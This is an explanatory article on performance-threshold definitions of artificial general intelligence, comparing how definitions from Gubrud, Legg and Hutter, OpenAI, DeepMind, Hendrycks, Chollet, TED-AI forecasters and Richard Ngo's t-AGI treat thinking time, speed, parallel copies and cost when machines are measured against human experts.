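# Definitions of AGI as a performance threshold, and how thinking time and speed enter the comparison with human experts

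## What it means to define AGI by performance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Researchers have never agreed on when a system would count as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society noted that month in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man had offered a definition, a test or a threshold.

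Many definitions of AGI are performance thresholds. Under such a definition, a system qualifies once it does a set of tasks at a stated level, however it does them. The level is usually that of a human comparator, such as the median adult, a skilled worker, or the best expert in a field. This leaves open how long the system may think and how fast it may run, which can determine whether it passes.

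Suppose an expert spends 8 hours finding the cause of an obscure fault in a large computer program. Three machines find the same cause and explain it equally well. Machine A needs 80 hours. Machine B needs 1 hour but goes through a hundred times as many reasoning steps as the expert. Machine C needs 8 hours, with 10,000 copies of itself working at once. Which of them has matched the expert?

### Performance and process

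Defining AGI by performance means judging a system only by its results, so all three machines could still qualify so far. Burnell and colleagues took this approach in a framework they wrote at Google DeepMind. They divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and assess what a system can accomplish with each, regardless of mechanism. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of an earlier DeepMind scale of AGI levels, gave a practical reason for the same choice in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Morris considers how these systems produce their output an important scientific question, but thinks one can describe what they do without answering it first.

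Others define AGI by a system's internal workings or by how it learns. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, treats intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. For Chollet, the solved fault would prove little until we knew how much practice each machine had had on similar faults. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) sets Chollet's definition beside Pei Wang's, which is adaptation with limited resources, so the limits are part of the concept. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that performance definitions give researchers no direction, because a list of things a machine should be able to do doesn't show how to build one.

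A more common complaint is that a machine with a good score on a human exam cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American. This is a serious problem for any threshold based on exam questions. It matters less when the test is the work itself, such as finding a fault, because success shows that the machine did the work. Even then, one success does not show how well the machine would do on the next fault.

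The choice between the two kinds of definition can settle a dispute before anyone runs a test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions considered, the claim held only under the performance family. It did not hold under definitions based on learning efficiency, and it was undecided under the economic ones because there was not enough evidence that machines were replacing labour.

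### The blanks in a threshold

"Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" is, as Aguilera Briones observes, a phrase with several settings hidden in it: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and holds that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone fixes these settings. In Majumdar's notation a threshold looks like this:

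$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

A system $A$ attempts a task $\tau$, drawn at random from an agreed mixture of tasks $\mu$, within a budget $B$. Its score $\Pi$ is averaged over hypothetical repeated runs. The system passes if its score reaches the level $\theta$ on all but a small share $\delta$ of the tasks. The budget covers computation, memory, the number of samples or attempts, elapsed time, and calls to outside tools. The level $\theta$ is based on human performance, so the humans' budget matters too, because an expert rarely scores the same after 8 hours as after 8 minutes.

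Each symbol has to be defined. The DeepMind levels paper did not name the tasks for its scale or specify how many a system must master, according to Scientific American. For the human comparison group, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. All three machines would look formidable against that sample, since most adults would never find the fault, but they might look ordinary against specialists in that program.

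The share of tasks a machine can do is easy to confuse with how reliably it does each one. A machine that solves every kind of problem half the time has breadth but not reliability. It would have the same average score as a machine that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, which is reliable on the problems it can solve but lacks breadth.

A model normally works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, and the choice of harness can greatly change its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model for its tools to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after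 being given a calculator. They want human participants to have the same tools as the machine.

Definitions of AGI usually set no limit on time or money. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, collected nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas, and none limits how long the machine may take over a task or what it may spend. Gubrud's comes nearest, with systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed", and one other measures a task's difficulty by the resources it demands. Cost does appear in a definition that pollsters have put to AI researchers, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Burnell and colleagues require the same instructions, answer format and tools for a fair comparison, but set no time limit. They measure speed separately, remarking that a system that fixes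 a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Under their approach, Machine A would get full marks for finding the fault and a separate, poor mark for speed.

Most benchmark reports also leave out how long people had to answer. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Forty-nine gave a human score for comparison, and only one of those stated a time limit. The team also compared 20 models with people. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and got the question afterwards, but only six beat people who knew the question beforehand and could look for as long as they liked. Extra viewing time alone raised human accuracy by about nine percentage points. Quick questions about pictures are very different from expert work, but time also affects the comparison on tasks that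 last days. In *PaperBench* (2025), a test of replicating AI research papers, OpenAI's o1 was ahead of the human participants at first, but they overtook it after 24 hours.

A definition that leaves time and cost unspecified can favour humans. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the humans in PaperBench had four times the machine's time budget, and on another benchmark, WeirdML, models spend a few dollars on a task that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

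Some evaluators do specify how much time people have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes human participants' time and resources among the details to report. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build a working AI agent, two people attempted each problem with a soft limit of four hours and a named AI assistant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human specialists had 8 hours to get the best score they could.

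### How a language model thinks

What "80 hours" or "a hundred times as many steps" could mean for a machine depends on how it works. The systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units whose connections carry adjustable strengths, which training sets. It handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the computer sends the text so far through all the layers once. This is a pass, and it yields a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the next pass. (Engineers can speed this up by letting a smaller model guess several tokens ahead, which the large one then checks in a single pass.)

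A model has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of successive operations in one pass whether the question is easy or hard. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth and practical size can solve every instance of certain problems in one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate work. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, and the chain can grow as long as the problem requires.

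Developers call such a text a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that ends up ground and then drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube", while one that reasoned first checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra computation is test-time compute, meaning the computation a trained model uses to answer, as opposed to what its developers used to train it.

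The operator largely decides how much computation a model uses on a question. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the software extends the model's thinking by suppressing the stop marker when the model is about to finish and appending the word "Wait". The operator can also run many copies on the same question and take the majority answer. A model therefore has no single natural thinking time to compare with the expert's 8 hours, and each score applies to one of many possible settings.

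### Clock time and steps

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock while a person or machine does a task. Measuring it for people takes a little care. The PaperBench participants worked part-time over four weeks, and the organisers counted only hours of active work and hours when a participant's experiments were running. An expert who works 80 hours at the office takes two weeks, while machine A, which needs no sleep, finishes in three days and eight hours.

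Serial compute is computation whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors cannot shorten it. Parallel compute can run on many processors, or in many copies, at the same time. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. Ten helpers will speed up an easy puzzle, where many squares can be filled independently, but not a hard one, where each square depends on the others. Most real work mixes the two. If one of the expert's 8 hours consisted of deductions that each depended on the one before, machine C would need at least an hour no matter how many copies it ran, assuming each copy reasoned at the expert's pace and found no shortcut.

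*Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between total tokens and waiting time. A small model answered competition mathematics problems by majority vote among 64 parallel chains. The longest chain, which determines the wait, averaged about 32,000 tokens, and all the chains together came to about 946,000. Another method ran the chains one after another and stopped once enough of them agreed. It reached the same accuracy with 680,000 tokens, more than a quarter fewer, but the wait was over twenty times as long because the tokens were generated in sequence.

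The three machines differ in the same way. There is no agreed way to count the steps in human thought, so the comparison below uses the expert's 8 hours as one unit. It assumes that machine A and each copy of machine C reason at the expert's pace, and that machine B works in a single chain.

| | Wall-clock time | Longest chain of steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 hours | 1 | 1 |
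| Machine A | 80 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Machine B | 1 hour | 100 | 100 |
| Machine C | 8 hours | 1 | 10,000 |

B is the fastest, C needs the shortest chain of reasoning, and A takes the fewest steps in total. All three meet a performance threshold that sets no limit on time or steps, and so would a machine that took a century. A limit of 8 hours of elapsed time excludes only A, while a limit of twenty times the expert's total steps excludes only B and C.

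Whether a machine may have more clock time than the expert is a separate question from whether it may take more steps in the same clock time, either in one fast chain like B's or spread over copies like C's. If someone moves machine A to hardware that runs ten times as fast, it takes the same steps but finishes in 8 hours. A judge who failed it for being late now has to pass it, but a judge who failed it for needing ten times the expert's reasoning has no reason to change the verdict.

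## The main definitions and what each says about time

Few published definitions of AGI specify whether to judge a machine by the hours it takes or by the steps it takes. They are more precise about which humans to compare it with. That choice also bears on time, because much of the difference between an ordinary adult and an expert comes from years of practice.

### The first definition, and one without humans

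Gubrud's definition comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He feared a war machine that could run itself, and used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for the software it would need. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious or work like a brain.

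Gubrud used "speed" to mean the speed of the brain, not the time a job takes. He was thinking of hardware, and noted that electronic components already passed signals a million times faster than neurons. Machine A reasons at the expert's pace, so on a literal reading it rivals the brain in speed, even though it finishes the job 72 hours after the expert.

Ten years later Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left human beings out altogether. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent whatever, and described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it, which they call universal intelligence, is

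$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is a single environment (Majumdar used the same letter for a mixture of tasks). The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. $V$ is the agent's expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over $E$, the set of environments that a computer program could generate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

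The formula doesn't measure time or penalize computation. The environment waits for the agent's next move, so an agent that ponders every move for a year gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that it is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it.

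Universal intelligence also puts every agent on one continuous scale, without a threshold for AGI, so somebody else has to choose one. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that no system with finite resources could do well across such a vast set of environments. That objection is fair when the measure is used as an engineering goal, but weaker when it is used to rank agents.

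### Definitions by paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, points out that this leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Outperform" is just as vague about time, since the definition sets no deadline, and it sets no price either. An employer who needs a fault fixed by Friday would consider a late answer bad work, while a mathematician who has waited ten years for a proof would happily wait another month.

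Surveys of AI researchers have defined high-level machine intelligence in two different ways. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the largest surveys since, used a stricter definition that required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. A machine that keeps accounts as well as an average bookkeeper, at ten times the wage, could count towards Müller and Bostrom's threshold but not towards Grace's. Neither definition limited how long the machine could take.

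The most closely specified definition of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The institute uses human performance in 2025 as the baseline, so the standard does not rise as workers improve with the help of AI. The definition sets no time limit, and a slow system fails the cost test only if its running time makes it too expensive. A footnote to the same article, however, describes the milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th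 percentile.

### Levels and scores

The DeepMind scale, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, has several levels instead of one threshold. Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert AGI the 90th and Virtuoso AGI the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who can do the task. For writing English, for example, Morris and colleagues compare the machine only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. They judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and set no limit on its time or cost.

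*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that "can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To make this measurable, it takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human cognition that psychologists based on about a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. A grader can try the tasks by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. OpenAI has since replaced both models in the original assessment, but their scores show how the scheme works.

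| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

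Speed has ten sub-tests worth 1% each. They include scanning a text for a target, copying as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds, doing simple arithmetic, reacting to a signal, and drawing circles with a mouse for 20 seconds. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned the points for reading, writing and arithmetic and missed the other seven, so both scored 3% on speed, although GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's. Much of the shortfall comes from difficulty with pictures and sound, which several of the tests use, rather than from slow thinking. GPT-4 could not process them, and GPT-5 processed them slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues add that GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

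Because AGI means a score of 100%, a machine that failed every speed test but did everything else perfectly would score 90% and fall short. Time also enters in a few other places, such as the ability to keep up a spoken conversation without long delays. But all of this concerns simple tasks that a person does in seconds or minutes. The scheme doesn't time longer deliberation, so Machine A could read, copy and multiply as quickly as anyone, get full marks for speed, and then spend 80 hours on the fault.

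*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles to object to the total score, because an average hides gaps, whereas in people a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. Equal weights are harder to defend for speed than for memory, since many slow readers have been excellent mathematicians, while someone who cannot form new memories cannot hold down most jobs.

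### Definitions by learning

Chollet's 2019 definition, "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", measures how much skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience, taking into account how far the new tasks differ from that experience. It doesn't count time, so two systems with the same prior knowledge that reach the same skill from the same hundred examples score equally, even if one studied them for a minute and the other for a month. Chollet mentioned time, computation and energy as other kinds of efficiency one could measure, but left them out of the formal definition.

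Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would drop the term AGI and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. They argue that definitions based on doing tasks have no obvious measure of progress except a growing number of benchmarks, while definitions based on learning can use the speed at which a system adapts to a new task. Their proposal therefore counts the time a system takes to learn a job, not the time it takes to do the job once it has learned. If machine A needed 80 hours for its first obscure fault and one hour for the next, someone timing the first job would think it hopeless, but Goldfeder and colleagues would be impressed by how quickly it learned.

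### The median human and the top expert

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, use AGI to mean a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the Competent level on Morris's scale, although that level is defined relative to skilled adults rather than all people.

Their bar for artificial superintelligence is much higher, and it includes speed. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably beat them and take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which gives it a year at most. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence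 and let it do the task. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure did not include time. The 2026 paper includes it in the description of superintelligence but not in that of AGI.

Genewein and colleagues place a machine that equals human experts across the board but does not exceed them between AGI and full superintelligence, though they say it would "arguably" already be a form of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "AGI" for a machine close to that level. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) equates AGI with top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". By November the group had changed the wording slightly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to be better than top experts, and describes it as AI that can automate all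 white-collar work.

TED-AI has no stated limit on time or money. The remark about white-collar work implies some limit on both, because a firm couldn't automate its office with a system that always missed deadlines or cost more than the firm earned. Nobody has specified how much slower or more expensive than the staff the system may be.

### Better than most people, worse than every specialist

Suppose a system does every cognitive task better than the median adult but worse than anyone who does that task for a living. For example, it drafts contracts better than most people but worse than any lawyer.

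This system is AGI by the informal definition that Genewein and colleagues use. It falls far short of TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, and it fails Grace's question because it does not outperform any worker at their own job. On Morris's scale it rates no higher than Emerging, since it performs worse than every skilled adult. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a median human and Competent AGI are at the same level.

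Under other definitions, the answer depends on how a word is interpreted. "Humans" in OpenAI's charter could mean people in general or the people who do the work. The second reading is more natural, because specialists do most economically valuable work, and on that reading the system fails. If Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" is taken literally, a machine could qualify in medicine without being able to treat patients, because a typical human can't. They presumably meant a typical doctor. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the result would depend on the test scores, because someone just above the median adult may be well below a well-educated one. Chollet would ask how the system had acquired its skills.

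The median adult is an odd comparator because the difficulty of the bar varies so much by task. The median adult scores close to zero on specialised work, so almost any program that sometimes succeeds will pass. The bar is high only for things that nearly everybody does well, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Real systems are also uneven, so one that fell between the median adult and the specialist on every task would be unusual. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

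Preparation time also matters, since many median adults could find the fault if they had several years of training. Much of the gap between the median human and the expert comes from time spent learning, and a definition that names only "the median human" doesn't specify how much of that time the human gets. Such a definition usually doesn't specify working time either. Richard Ngo's t-AGI is unusual among performance thresholds because it specifies how long the human experts have for the task.

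### Whether a definition may exclude most humans

Many people find it absurd for a definition of general intelligence to exclude most humans. Hendrycks and colleagues treat humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, and aim to measure what well-educated individuals commonly possess, not their pooled knowledge and skill. No human would ever have met the TED-AI standard, because nobody has been a top expert in virtually every field. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (September 2026), the consultancy Forrester raises the same objection against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write the definition with Hendrycks. Forrester thinks several of the ten requirements that Marcus later set out in a bet look more like superintelligence.

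On the other hand, a threshold for machines need not also be a test for people. People are general largely as a group, because some become surgeons and others tax lawyers, and a society can draw on both. Gubrud imagined a single machine that could be used wherever a human mind would otherwise be needed. Such a machine would have to do the surgeon's thinking and the lawyer's, and a machine at the median adult's level could do neither. Gubrud's definition, the oldest, is therefore closer in this respect to TED-AI than to the median human. An employer or a government that wants to know when machines could take over skilled work also learns little from comparing them with people who cannot do that work.

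The objection that a definition excludes most people also applies to the milder definitions. If a machine must beat the median adult on each of ten abilities, few adults would pass the same test. If the abilities were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would pass. The share is higher in practice because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But even with a correlation of 0.5 between every two abilities, and scores that follow a bell curve, only one adult in eleven would pass. Requiring breadth therefore excludes most people even when the standard for each ability is the median adult rather than an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge something similar about their own scale, where 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, not just anyone with a college degree.

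Goldfeder and colleagues reject the premise, shared by both sides, that humans are general. They argue that humans specialize in the tasks evolution made important, and seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, who loses to ordinary chess software. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a universal computer, because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

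If Hassabis and Musk can allow the brain as much time as it needs, it is hard to see why a machine should have to be quick to count as general. Anyone who holds machines to real deadlines should hold humans to them too, and by that standard humans are much less general than they look.

The complaint about exclusion seems right about names, since calling TED-AI "human-level" is misleading when no human is at that level in every area. But the complaint seems wrong about thresholds, because the expert threshold is useful for answering a question about skilled work that the median threshold can't answer.

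### How far apart the forecasts lie

Forecasts for these milestones run from the next year or so to the next century.

| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI by the criteria of Metaculus, a forecasting website | Its users, early 2026 | Median about 2033 |
| High-level machine intelligence (every task, better and more cheaply) | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 2047 |
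| 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 2116 |

TED-AI has the earliest date in the table even though it has the highest human comparator. Different people made these forecasts, with different information. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026, largely in response to an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. The estimate came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute had questioned its panel half a year earlier, and the survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. The Metaculus date is early partly because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the website's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions.

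The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The forecast is for when the experts will agree, which may be later than when the first machine that qualifies as AGI is built.

Comparing two answers from the same survey removes some of these differences. In 2023 the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and their median for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. An occupation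 consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The 69-year gap seems to come almost entirely from what respondents pictured when they read "tasks" or "occupations", rather than from the words' meanings.

Later reports of a forecast can also attach the wrong definition to it. In one chapter of a text that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" to the 2047 forecast, although the respondents had answered a much stricter question about every task. A reader would conclude that researchers expected only a typical worker's competence in 2047.

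None of the definitions behind these forecasts sets a time limit, at least as published. Two respondents could both expect that in a given year a machine will equal the best experts but take ten times as long, yet one could forecast that year and the other a later year, when hardware is faster.

### The definitions side by side

Of the definitions here, only Gubrud's and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a condition of AGI itself. The two definitions that include an explicit price both come from groups that poll forecasters. "Open" in the table means the wording sets no condition.

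| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence | The human brain | Speed of the brain; time per task open | Open |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | All computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | None | Open; counts turns, not seconds | Open |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Open | Open |
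| Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence | Most human professions | A typical human | Open | Open |
| Grace and colleagues' high-level machine intelligence | Every task, except where being human is itself an advantage | Human workers | Open | Below the cost of human workers |
| Morris and colleagues' levels, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Unskilled humans, then the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, then everybody | Open | Open |
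| Chollet, 2019 | A chosen scope of tasks, judged by how the system learns them | None fixed | Open; counts experience, not hours | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Speed on simple tasks is 10% of the score; hard tasks open | Open |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI, 2026 | Most cognitive tasks | The median human | Open | Open |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Large groups of experts | Faster, by a factor of about ten or more | Open |
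| TED-AI, as Kokotajlo and colleagues use it, 2026 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Open | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Open | At most five times the cost of human labour |

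## Measuring machines by how long the task takes a human

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested replacing the single AGI threshold with a scale of human working time. He called a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-hour AGI, for example, outperforms most experts who have an hour per task. Ngo gave examples for six values of t.

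| Time t | One of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering a question about a short text |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Writing a large piece of software, such as an operating system |
| 1 year | Almost anything |

Ngo thought the scale could stop at a year because people can nearly always divide a longer project, even the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. He compared machines with experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess, for example, means little. At the time, he considered existing systems 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

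### Only the human has a time limit

The t in t-AGI limits only the human's time. A model could take a minute to decide whether a sentence is grammatical and still be a 1-second AGI. In the example of the obscure fault, all three machines beat experts who have 8 minutes, because no expert would find the fault that quickly. The machines only draw with experts who find it within 8 hours, and Ngo's definition requires a win. Machine A's 80 hours make no difference to either result.

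Ngo's definition deliberately doesn't specify how many copies of a system may run, or for how long. He thought the most principled measure of these resources would be the share of the world's computing power that the system needs, but he didn't expect it to matter much. In his view, the hard part is usually doing a task at all, and a system that can do it will almost always need only a negligible share.

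Such a measure would rule out extremely expensive machines but not slow ones. If Machine A ran on a single computer, it would look the best of the three even though it takes ten times as long as the expert. Any machine's share would also fall whenever somebody built a data centre, even if the machine took the same steps in the same time.

Ngo measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. People struggle to stay coherent over long periods, and he saw reasons to think language models would struggle more. Longer tasks take a model further from the situations in its training data, and training on them takes more computation and calendar time. He therefore expected machines to far surpass humans on short tasks before catching up on long ones. The first machine to beat experts given 100 hours per task should be much better than any human at one-hour tasks.

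Ngo also extended the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year, though nobody could run that test. The superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe must also outdo large groups of people, but it has to finish sooner than they do.

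### A physicist's one-second answer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the time a person spends on a task leaves out the years spent building the expertise for it. The string theorist Edward Witten can answer many questions in his field within a second, using intuitions built up over a career. Byrnes suggested requiring the human to start out knowing only things that appear on the internet several times.

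As an example from his own work, he described spending a month or two puzzling over a new type of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. Afterwards, if somebody proposed a laser with a lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the consequences. Ngo replied that it depends on how one describes the task. He said that a month of original lidar research would take a 1-month AGI. But he thought it unfair to compare an AI with one expert on the particular questions that expert had been studying, since GPT-4 would probably know things about lidar that the expert didn't.

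Ngo's reply works for the lidar example, because one can add a month of learning to t. It works less well for the Witten example, because adding his education to t would turn every question about string theory into a task of several decades, and the scale stops at one year.

They also disagreed about who may choose the questions. Ngo suspected that one would have to cherry-pick to find questions that Witten could answer and GPT-4 couldn't. Byrnes proposed letting Witten set a question that no AI could hope to answer, and then answer it himself. Ngo said that one could also ask an AI to set a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a complicated enough math problem. Byrnes thought the one-second limit would be cheating, because Witten's question put no time limit on the AI. If GPT-4 couldn't answer in five minutes, he said, it probably couldn't answer in a thousand years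 either. Ngo asked why the limit was cheating when the point of his scale was to compare what machines can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time, and Byrnes let the matter drop.

Ngo was right about his own definition, but a machine that wins because the human ran out of time has only beaten a hurried expert, and it might lose at a larger t. Byrnes's remark about a thousand years was also about the models of 2023, which gained little from running longer. Models that reason at length before answering do benefit from more time, so giving the machine unlimited time is a bigger concession now than when Ngo made it.

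Byrnes also doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard for machines. He expected that language models would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but thought they would need new algorithms to do a month of original lidar research. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise predict. He also thought it would be longer than Byrnes supposed before models could summarise such a book as well as an expert.

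### How METR measures a time horizon

Ngo's scale didn't include a test. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have since built a similar measure for software. It rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model passes or fails each task, and the human time is used only to grade the task's difficulty. t-AGI, by contrast, compares the quality of the machine's work with the human's.

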